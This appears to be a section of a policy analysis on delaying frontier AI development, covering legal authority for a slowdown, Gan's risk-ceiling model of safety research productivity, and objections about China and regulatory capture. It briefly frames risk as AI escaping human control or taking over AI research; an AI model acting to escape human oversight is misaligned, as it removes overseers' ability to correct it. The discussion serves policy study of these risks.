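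A two-month delay could still help officials who were nearly ready. In the earlier comparison of milestones and response routes, a new state law that followed a use milestone came two months late at today's pace, so with this delay it would arrive just in time. With a 12-month delay, an ordinary US rule begun at a test milestone would be five months early instead of seven months late, and a state law begun at an effect milestone would be two months early instead of ten months late. A new international agreement would still be two months late, even if governments started at the earliest milestone.

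These gains depend on the slowdown starting in time, and a mandatory slowdown needs a legal basis. If Congress began in December 2026 and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, a waiting period would start in December 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be able to take over AI research by then. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities would take even longer to come into force.

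The AI Futures Project believes the US government could order a slowdown today with little preparation, though it accepts that some measures may need Congress. A reader's comment on its blog disputes this, pointing out that no existing statute mentions computing-power shares or frontier training runs. The objection is serious because courts require clear permission from Congress on major questions. A slowdown that starts within months would therefore probably have to be voluntary, at least at first.

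### What the extra time would have to achieve

Extra time reduces the danger only if somebody uses it well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, the time a rival would need to catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

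Gan takes many of the numbers from an illustration by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, developers need 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to it, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job at least 17.2 months. If safety research is only *q* times as productive as Gan assumes, the job takes at least

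17.2 / q

months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12, so it can't keep both promises if *q* is below about 0.57.

This is a minimum, because a company that used every chip for safety would never build the final model. Gan also describes a workable plan, in which the company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs one-eighth of its chips instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. With this plan, the company can keep both promises if *q* is at least 0.69. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

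Slowing down can also make things worse, because if safety research achieves nothing, developers spend more months running dangerous models. A rule that made them do research with models 21 months old would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. In Gan's analysis, using the full year of permitted delay requires a 21-month lag, so 60 to 90 days looks very modest by comparison.

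Lawmakers could plan more easily around a cap on computing power, because they can estimate the resulting delay in advance. Under a risk ceiling, the delay would depend on how productive safety research is. It is 12 months in Gan's main scenario, but 25 months if safety research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

Gan calls the numbers judgements, not estimates, and surveys of AI researchers put the risk far below 75%. The productivity bounds stay the same at lower risk levels because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The model also leaves out anything lawmakers might do with the year. A good law passed in that time would make the delay more valuable than Gan's figures suggest.

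### Objections and replies

Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop, considers Anthropic's 14-day waits far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he calculates that if AI were six generations from escaping human control, the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days, assuming no research happened during them (Häggström, 2026). Lifland considers the 60-to-90-day version too short as well, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

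Amodei replies that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. Lifland also sees value in the practice, because a company that has run a 14-day wait will know how to separate research from other work, which should make a longer wait easier to introduce. But 14 days gives lawmakers almost no extra time.

A more common objection is that China would catch up. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months but, as in Gan's example of a leader that halts alone, expects the follower to need about a year to catch up. It adds that racing ahead with poor security could give China better models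 to steal.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the more important US advantage is its AI computing power, which is about nine times China's. As AI does more of the research, that advantage should let the United States speed up again faster than China can. Parrack also considers how this could fail, for example if China pooled its chips while US companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls stopped working. The replies suggest that a delay of a few months would be an acceptable risk. They do not support a unilateral slowdown of much more than a year, and the quickest plausible treaty takes 31 months.

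David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to suit themselves, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. This criticism is somewhat convincing for mandatory audits and embedded evaluators, which large companies can afford more easily. It is less convincing for a waiting period, because the company with the best model would lose the most by leaving it unused.

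Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted protection from regulation probably wouldn't ask for either. But Anthropic's earlier draft bill would have made it hard for the government to block a model, so lawmakers have good reason to write the details themselves.

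Slowing down would also delay the benefits of better AI, which IFP says could include faster economic growth and new cures. IFP would therefore slow only the research that poses severe risks, and only once companies crossed a threshold. The size of the loss depends on how long the delay lasts and how it is designed. In Gan's model, under the plan that starts with a year of safety research, customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years and 13% of the value they would have received over five years. A cap could initially help customers, because in Larsen and Dean's example it raises their share of computing power from 19% to 51%.

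A government might be able to increase safety research without slowing development, but this would give lawmakers no extra time. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research early on could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability.
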